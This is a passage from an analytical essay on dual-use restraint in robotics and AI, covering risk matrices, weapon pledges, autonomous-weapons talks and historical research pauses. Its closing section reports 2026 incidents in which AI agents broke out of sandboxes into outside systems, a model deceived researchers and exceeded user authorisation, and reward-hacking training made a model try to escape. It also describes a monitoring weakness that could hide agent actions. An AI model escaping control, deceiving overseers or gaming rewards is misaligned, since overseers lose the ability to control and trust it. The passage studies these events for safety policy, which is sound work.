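| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The paper doesn't score any examples, but its method can be applied to Betaflight. Betaflight's likelihood of harmful use is 3 because it is mature, free to download and already in attack drones. An armed group could use it to kill people repeatedly and in many places, so its severity is also 3. The product is 9, for which the paper advises reducing the risk drastically or avoiding it altogether. This fits the paper's comparison, in which drone flight software is riskier than an open-source surgical robot because people are more likely to misuse it and can do harm on a larger scale.

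Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer is harder to score. They tested it on two small humanoids, and turning it into a weapon would take a lot of engineering, so its likelihood is 1. If they are right that a hacker could use such a layer to turn a fleet of driverless cars against people, its severity is 3. The product is 3, which is a medium risk in the paper's matrix but a low one in the caption, where scores from 1 to 3 may need no action. The caption also includes 6 in both the medium and the high range.

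This looks like a slip, but it matters for robot control architectures because many papers on them probably belong in the same corner of the matrix, where misuse is unlikely soon but harm could be severe later. Researchers could take the score as a reason to add safeguards or as permission to do nothing.

The three severity levels are also very coarse. In the earlier soup illustration, harms of 30 and 3,000 led to very different verdicts on obedient robots, yet both could count as "high". And the matrix doesn't account for what withholding would achieve, so Betaflight would score 9 even if taking it offline prevented no attacks.

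The paper recommends that researchers use the matrix but also weigh the risk against the benefits of openness to science and society, and it acknowledges that the result is partly subjective. Because a company, a university and the people whom misuse might hurt will often disagree, it recommends involving a range of people in the decision and making the reasons public.

The researcher then has four options: accept the risk, avoid it by pausing or not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or a government. Besides the forms of restraint described earlier, the paper suggests licence terms that prohibit certain uses and technical safeguards such as monitoring, protection against tampering, and geofencing, which keeps a robot inside or outside a given area. The armed groups got round what was essentially geofencing, so its protection depends on whether users can replace the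 software that enforces it.

### Four practices for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin contrast robotics with biology. BioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk. Roboticists have no comparable screening, little guidance, and often no training in dual use. The paper proposes four practices:

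- **Education.** Teachers would cover dual use and security in ordinary robotics courses, for example when students design a robot for a particular job. Separate ethics classes can seem unrelated to engineering.
- **Incentives for assessing risk.** Funders could require an assessment, journals could have reviewers check it, and professional societies could give awards for good ones. Heads of laboratories could simply ask their students what might go wrong.
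- **Moderation of high-risk material.** Journals, conferences and preprint servers could screen papers. Code repositories could ask users who they are and what they intend to do, as gene-synthesis companies already do.
- **Red lines.** Roboticists would agree on uses they reject and write them into licences. A developer could then cut off, refuse to update, blacklist or perhaps sue someone who broke the terms.

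Only moderation would directly restrict what other researchers can read. The paper suggests that robotics societies sort research and applications into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, similar to biosafety levels in biology, and keep unacceptable work out of mainstream journals and conferences. It doesn't name an architecture that belongs in the top category. Its closest example is research on swarming, a way of controlling many robots together, which it rates as more open to misuse than research on surgical robots. But this compares a control method with an application, and swarms can be used for search and rescue as well as for attacks.

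The two authors call for a change in research culture more than for new regulation. They object to closing research indiscriminately because they think openness has let people reproduce each other's results, build on them quickly and work together across borders. They also worry that companies or governments could use moderation as an excuse to close off research for their own benefit, and they want clear rules to prevent this. But they warn that if roboticists do nothing, the public may turn against them and governments may pass rules that harm open science.

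An article in IEEE Spectrum argues that harm from misused open robotics is more likely than harm from misused nuclear or biological research, because any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts, whereas nuclear and biological weapons require the resources of a state or something close to it. That is a reason for more caution, but it also makes withholding research less effective, because much of what an attacker needs is already on sale. The article gives no count of incidents for any of these fields, so the comparison is a plausible guess. It also gives no evidence that teaching, awards or screening would reduce misuse, though the first two cost little to try.

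### Boycotts and pledges

Some researchers and companies have set their own limits. In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, because it had opened a military AI research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. The university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

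The boycott succeeded quickly because a university depends on visitors, joint projects and its reputation among other academics much more than an arms manufacturer does. The promise excluded only one kind of weapon, so the same work on navigation or object recognition could still have gone into systems with a person in control. The boycott therefore addressed the danger of a machine that decides badly, but did little about the danger of a bad operator with an obedient machine.

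Four years later, Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, joined Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics and Unitree in writing an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Open Robotics describes the letter in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). It pledged not to put weapons on mobile robots or support others who do. The pledge covers both remote-controlled and autonomous robots, so it is broader than KAIST's promise about control. Boston Dynamics also prohibits its customers from arming its general-purpose robots.

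The pledge restricts Open Robotics but has little effect on how others use ROS. The organisation admits that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people from building weapons with its software. It can refuse only its own expertise and labour. A stricter licence for future versions might deter a company that worries about lawsuits and its reputation, but it is unlikely to deter an armed group that plants bombs.

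Righetti and Boulanin call the letter very narrow and want roboticists to identify other uses that should be off limits. For example, a burglar or an abusive partner could misuse a household robot without arming it.

Foundation, an American company launched by Sankaet Pathak in 2024, rejects the idea altogether. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, it released a video in May 2026 of its humanoid robot, Phantom, loading a mortar. The company says that it has a $24 million contract with the Pentagon and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports that the company has also said humanoids may become weapons by 2027. Foundation has a commercial interest in making these claims, and a video of a robot carefully loading a mortar doesn't show that it can fight.

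The video shows how hard it will be to apply a pledge about weaponised robots to humanoids. Arming a four-legged robot usually means mounting a gun on it, which is a visible modification, but a humanoid with good hands can pick up weapons made for people. If a general-purpose model can load a dishwasher, it may need only new training data or new instructions to load a mortar. An obedient robot that loads a mortar for soldiers to aim also isn't an autonomous weapon, since it doesn't select a target.

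Pathak wants to go further and reduce human involvement when speed matters, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. He named his company after Isaac Asimov's fiction and appeals to the part of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. Winfield's A-robot followed the same principle in its rescues. The principle doesn't specify whom a robot may hurt to protect someone else, so it can be used to justify shooting people as well as rescuing them.

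Pathak mainly argues that refusing to arm robots achieves nothing when China and Russia don't share the scruple. The 2022 letter is a partial counterexample because Unitree, a Chinese company, signed it, though its signature doesn't bind the Chinese army. Pathak's argument is also stronger against a pledge by one company than against a rule that applies to every country. Ryan Gariepy, who founded Clearpath Robotics, disagrees with Pathak about the technology. He asks people whether they would let a robot handle all their email, and says that such systems "fail in unexpected ways". In 2014 his company was the first in the industry to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons.

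### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that keeps control of its software can attach conditions that Open Robotics can't. In spring 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Anthropic's model, Claude, to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump administration officials demanded the freedom to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and labeled Anthropic a national security risk.

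Amodei has raised two worries. The first is that autonomous systems may make bad decisions, a problem that would fade as the models improved. The second is that swarms of AI-controlled drones could form an unbeatable army or follow every civilian. Better models would make this second problem worse, because the danger comes from machines that do exactly what a powerful operator wants. A guarantee about fully autonomous weapons addresses the first worry more directly than the second, since a government could also watch its citizens with drones that never select a target.

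The dispute suggests that a single supplier can achieve only a limited amount by setting conditions, since OpenAI and other leading developers were willing to go on supplying the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had obtained safeguards meant to keep its system out of autonomous weapons. Its later principles rule out support for systems that use force without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and operating limits set by people. What this excludes depends on who decides what is appropriate, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about whether a contract permits a particular weapon.

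Both companies wanted to limit a use of a general model, but neither proposed to stop developing the model or ways to connect it to machines. The limit they asked for was a contract term, so it would not bind another supplier or anyone using an open model.

The dispute led to protests and a handful of resignations, including that of a leading robotics expert at OpenAI. Giving up their jobs makes the objectors credible, but they are too few to show what most AI or robotics researchers think. A useful survey would have to cover particular kinds of work, because someone might refuse to build a weapon that selects its own targets and still be happy to work on a robot that clears mines or carries wounded soldiers.

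### Export controls and US policy

Export controls can affect research long before anyone builds a weapon, because sending technical knowledge abroad can count as an export. But the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls among some 40 countries, has broad exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. US export rules have a similar exemption for research that scientists intend to publish. The controls therefore usually don't cover a university group that designs and publishes a general control architecture, but they do cover a company selling a finished military drone.

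The US exemption from export controls depends on an intention to publish, so a group that shares a risky design only with trusted colleagues abroad may need a licence, even though posting it on the internet would have required none. Righetti and Boulanin note that roboticists will probably have to work out at some point whether export controls apply to them, usually without training.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many designs could satisfy this requirement. These might include a planner that shows its plan to a commander, or a learned policy that can fire only inside an area a commander has chosen.

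The Spokesman-Review reports that the Pentagon was rewriting the policy in mid-2026, after President Trump directed officials to take account of the rapid development of AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed strict limits on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill, but the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected them. The committee's version of the bill would require the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems and to ensure that human commanders remain responsible for the use of force.

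Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, argues that critics overlook how much autonomy armed forces already use, for instance in ship-based guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In his view, humans are still responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but the last decision they are responsible for comes earlier. His argument helps more with assigning blame than with predicting what a weapon will hit, since a commander can accept full responsibility for an attack without being able to predict it.

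### What the Geneva talks would restrict

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the debate concerns what a weapon does rather than what it looks like. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if a person makes every decision about targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

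The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has drafted a definition along these lines. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the characteristics of its targets in advance.

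Several architectures could meet this definition. A behaviour-based weapon that fires whenever a sensor detects a certain radar signal would qualify, even without a plan or a model of its surroundings. A learned policy that recognises tanks would also qualify. Adding a supervising module would not change this unless the module waited for a human decision.

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function were irrelevant, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. A government could not avoid the definition by calling a weapon mainly remote-controlled if it could also select targets by itself. The chair distinguished this from cases where the people planning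 an attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. If the planners name only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, it still counts as autonomous.

Some of the group's draft provisions come close to restricting an architecture. The first three in this table come from the December 2025 draft. The last comes from a July 2026 draft described in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

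| Draft provision | What it would mean for the weapon's control architecture |
|---|---|
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | It could not set itself a new mission or learn its way into one during an attack |
| People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | It would need an off switch or a built-in end, but not necessarily both |
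| Its users limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | It would need some way of enforcing limits, which could be a planner or a supervising module |
| Its operation is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | A learned policy would probably find this harder to meet than a planner whose plan people can read |

The rule on mission parameters comes closest to prohibiting an autonomous architecture. The rule on deactivation resembles the shutdown condition in *Corrigibility*. But a weapon that nobody could recall might still comply if it destroyed itself after an hour, and it could harm the people below during that time.

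These provisions apply only to weapons, so they would not stop a laboratory from putting a controller that revises its own goals into a vacuum cleaner. Under the December draft, states "should" ensure the first three. The draft does require states to take its measures into account when they design and develop such weapons, so it would affect some military research, but each state could choose its own design to comply.

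The final wording may also be weaker. At a meeting the week after the report was adopted, Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The rule on mission parameters seems to have survived in some form, because Turkey stated for the record that it does not exclude autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data.

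The ICRC's own additions are to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. A weapon with the bus on its target list might strike after the soldiers have left and the passengers have returned. Better control software might notice the change, but a list that contains only tanks avoids the problem whatever the control architecture.

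None of this would affect the kind of drone Betaflight makes possible, as long as a pilot chooses the target and flies the drone into it. The general laws of war still apply, so deliberately attacking civilians with such a drone is already illegal. But rules written for autonomous weapons do not cover an obedient weapon used by a malicious operator, and an armed group that ignores the laws that do is unlikely to respect a new protocol. Even adding a veto like the one in Arkin's ethical governor would not bring a drone under the definition if a person still selected every target and the software could only block the attack.

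In November 2026 the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, and seven countries had proposed negotiations. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to spend two years working out an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control.

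Anews reports that the experts can now develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations, but the Geneva talks proceed by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up all the others.

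## Research halted or kept secret because of its dangers

Scientists have sometimes held back dangerous work much faster than the Geneva talks could, because fewer people had to agree. The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same five questions about each: what stopped, who decided, on what evidence, how long it lasted, and what ended it.

### Fission papers in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938, physicists found that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might make a power station or a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how physicists outside the dictatorships tried to keep the details from Germany. They wanted to continue the research without publishing it. Their first attempt collapsed after about two months, but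 the second lasted for the rest of the war.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left continental Europe to escape the Nazis, led the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret, working from New York. In 1935 he had already proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea, and they were right that the reactions he then had in mind would not work.

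Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard suggested keeping fission secret. Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. The evidence couldn't settle the disagreement because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission released.

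On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he told Joliot nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. Weart describes a vaguer letter, in which Szilard said that perhaps physicists should take steps and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, so the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

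The Columbia group had also found the neutrons, about two for each atom split, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Fermi still thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

Szilard and his friends then sent Paris a plan that was much better than the letter. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

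In early April, Joliot's team refused to join the agreement to withhold results. They believed in open science, expected someone else to break the agreement, and feared losing money for nuclear power research if others published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. They had also read a false claim in an American press release that a group in Washington had already announced their result. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

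The French also thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb that physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating enough of the rare form of uranium that splits easily. Their judgement was reasonable given the early evidence, but it covered only one design, and within about a year two others looked feasible.

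On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published a preliminary estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true value of about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible and helped prompt scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, which began to support research.

Secrecy became normal in Britain, France and Germany when war began in September 1939, but American journals went on publishing. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations. He then asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group, eventually made the same request.

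German scientists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that. Withholding the figure is still the clearest example of secrecy helping in any of these cases, although the benefit depended on a German mistake that nobody could have planned.

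In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without noticing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited group. It promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

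*The Smyth Report* dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Within weeks of Breit's letters, the committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States, and no government official took part. When Szilard had asked for official help, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The bomb had already revealed the main secret by the time the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of plutonium. That paper did not appear until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to an article quoted by karvind in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*.

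Breit had an easier job than Szilard. He needed American editors and a few laboratories to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed a rival team in Paris to agree. Breit also wrote as the chairman of an official-sounding committee, and his scheme protected authors' credit, as Szilard's second plan had. The war probably helped him most. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

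### Recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975

In 1974, biologists paused experiments but did not restrict publication. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and the biologist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. Colleagues objected because the virus causes tumours in rodents and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to prevent the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. They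 acknowledged that their concern rested on judgements of potential risk, because few experimental data existed, and called for an international meeting.

In February 1975, about seven months after a published letter called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, California. They replaced the pause with precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and set stricter ones for experiments that seemed riskier. They still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared epidemics did not occur.

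The scientists who signed the letter had almost no evidence of harm, but their request was reasonable because it delayed only a narrow set of experiments for a short time. Researchers used that time to develop weakened bacteria as a safeguard. However, the organisers of the meeting left biological weapons off the agenda. Weakened bacteria protect people from a laboratory's carelessness, but they offer little protection against someone who wants to cause an epidemic and can choose a stronger strain.

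Robot researchers can similarly contain an experiment by using a small, weak robot, as Vanderelst and Winfield did. The software is harder to contain, because anyone who obtains a copy can try to adapt it to a stronger machine.

### Influenza and government funding

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. That December a US government advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work.

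On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers themselves ended it, saying that several countries had reviewed their safety rules. They asked laboratories in countries that had not finished their reviews, including the United States, to wait.

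The attempt to withhold details failed much sooner. The advisory board reconsidered at the end of March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the two papers, which appeared that spring and summer. By then many people had seen the results, but further experiments still needed the cooperation of a few specialised laboratories.

The next pause came in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. That summer, federal laboratories had possibly exposed staff to live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

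None of these accidents happened in the kind of experiment that the government then paused. They still showed that well-equipped laboratories make mistakes, but they didn't show how much those experiments added to the danger. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one.

US policy changed direction again in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. Agencies also had to suspend federally funded work of this kind elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Officials could meet that condition without anyone learning more about the risk.

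A government can quickly and fairly precisely influence laboratories that depend on its funding. It has much less influence over companies that pay for their own research, which would be a serious gap in robotics, where private firms do much of the most advanced work.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

The molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. Many of the defences of people, animals and plants recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror-image one. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

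In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria and that funders refuse to support such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They estimated that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away. Adamala and some of the others had previously worked towards that goal.

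There was no mirror-image bacterium to test, so the evidence was an argument from known biology. That argument still carries weight because it rests on well-studied mechanisms that many species share, and specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology all contributed. But the condition for ending the restraint will be difficult to meet, because the most direct test would be to build the bacterium. The restraint does not cover single mirror-image molecules, so researchers can study how immune systems respond to them, but a favourable result might not hold for a living cell.

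The appeal was easier to accept than Szilard's because no laboratory was about to finish a mirror cell, and nobody had to give up a result that a rival might publish the following week. A laboratory that had already spent ten years building one would probably have been harder to persuade.

### Refusing alone

Norbert Wiener's refusal is the closest of these cases to robot control. During the Second World War, Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to predict an aircraft's path so that a gun could aim ahead of it. This mathematics later became part of cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

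In January 1947 *The Atlantic* published Norbert Wiener's letter *A Scientist Rebels*. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked for a copy of Wiener's wartime report, and he refused to send it. The atomic bomb had convinced him that scientists who do such work give enormous power to the people they least trust with it. He also said he would not publish future work that "irresponsible militarists" might use to do damage.

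Wiener acknowledged that the man requesting his wartime report could get it elsewhere with enough effort, so withholding it was only a protest. He still published *Cybernetics* in 1948, and the report itself appeared as an ordinary book in 1949. He could refuse to work on missiles, but he could not separate a theory of missile guidance from a theory of prediction that people also needed for radio, medicine and factories.

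Many scientists avoid certain research without announcing it publicly. For *Forbidden Knowledge*, which *Science* published in 2005, Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American university departments, in fields from neuroscience to computer science. The researchers said formal rules constrained them, but informal ones seemed to matter at least as much. Some avoided subjects they expected colleagues, activists or journalists to attack, and many had learned where the limits were by seeing someone else get into trouble.

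Informal decisions to hold back research rarely have a date, a stated reason or an end, so they are almost impossible to count afterwards. The interviews with 41 people show that such restraint occurs in very different fields, but not how common it is. Fear of controversy is also a different motive from fear of harm. A researcher may avoid a harmless subject because it attracts protests, yet continue with a dangerous one that gets little public attention.

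Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on language technology more directly about misuse in a survey reported in *Thorny Roses*. About 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, which 22.7% reported, was to choose tasks that seemed less open to misuse.

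These figures come from 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey, and those who finished it were probably more interested in the subject than most. Even so, the survey suggests that software researchers sometimes decide not to start a project because of how people might use it. The respondents didn't explain how they recognised a safe task. One hoped that niche tasks couldn't "be generalised such that they become harmful", but that rule would be hard to apply to a robot controller designed to generalise.

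### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating others. The evidence for this danger was mainly the model's writing and OpenAI's judgement about how people would use it.

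OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two researchers from Brown University published a model the same size as the full one, after spending about $50,000 on computing. Anyone with that much money and enough skill could therefore get round the restriction before it ended.

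The lack of misuse may mean that the model was fairly harmless and the delay achieved little, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Nobody released the full model immediately in a comparable setting, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right.

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access through its own servers instead of repeating the earlier experiment. This let it monitor customers and cut them off. The restriction was more durable, but it also served OpenAI's business, so outsiders could no longer easily tell how much of it came from caution about the research.

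### The AI pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 followed actual failures and concerned software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers. None of the companies' stated reasons for pausing involved a robot, although a language model can control a robot arm, as GPT-6 Astra did in the test with the doll.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked to smaller runs for stronger evidence that the models would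 behave as intended. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the pause did not cover all research, training or products. Some work resumed quickly under new controls, and safety research had priority for moving to the more secure systems. OpenAI estimates that one precaution, monitoring its models, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them.

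A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI ordered teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about. The company fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

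OpenAI set the conditions for restarting frontier AI training and decided when it had met them. In October two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

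OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model also tried to deceive the company's researchers. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The cancellation therefore delayed the release of a new Astra model by less than two months, and OpenAI continued to develop the same line of models in the meantime.

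Anthropic's pauses began in April with a freeze of about a month on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the exercises in which a model earns rewards. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and repaired those environments before using them again.

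In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside tester mistakenly left an internet connection open. It then paused cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments for unreleased models. By the end of August most of this training had resumed with a new monitor. Some environments stayed closed until a person could check them or Anthropic could improve the monitor.

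To test one possible cause, Anthropic also gave a model extra training on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

This comparison starts from the same model and changes the training, so it is better evidence of a cause than anything behind the recombinant DNA or influenza pauses. However, it comes from one company, and another language model simulated the results of every action. A company can fix or remove the faulty environments, which supports pausing long enough to do so rather than keeping the architecture secret.

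On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more advanced one, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

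Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can take a short pause on its own more easily than a long one. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but its longest interruption in 2026 lasted weeks, and its competitors were free to continue.

The incidents behind these pauses involved systems that went beyond what people had authorised, which is a danger of autonomy. Neither company said it had paused because a model was too obedient. A model that reliably stays within its authorised scope is safer to train and more attractive to customers, but it may also be more useful to a malicious operator.

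### Where restraint held

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | Evidence | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Some publication | Szilard and allies | First neutron measurements | Weeks | Joliot refused |
| Fission, 1940 | US publication | Breit's committee and editors | Stronger measurements, and war | Over five years | The bomb and the end of the war |
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Berg's committee | Possible risk, few data | Seven months | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar |
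| H5N1, 2012 | Experiments on spread | 39 researchers | Tests on ferrets | A year | The researchers, after safety reviews |
| US funding, 2014 | New grants for three viruses | US government | Laboratory accidents | Three years | Case-by-case review |
| Mirror bacteria | Attempts to build them | 38 scientists, by appeal | Argument from known biology | Since December 2024 | No end yet |
| Wiener | His help with missiles | Wiener | Experience of the atomic bomb | About two years for the report | Publication as a book |
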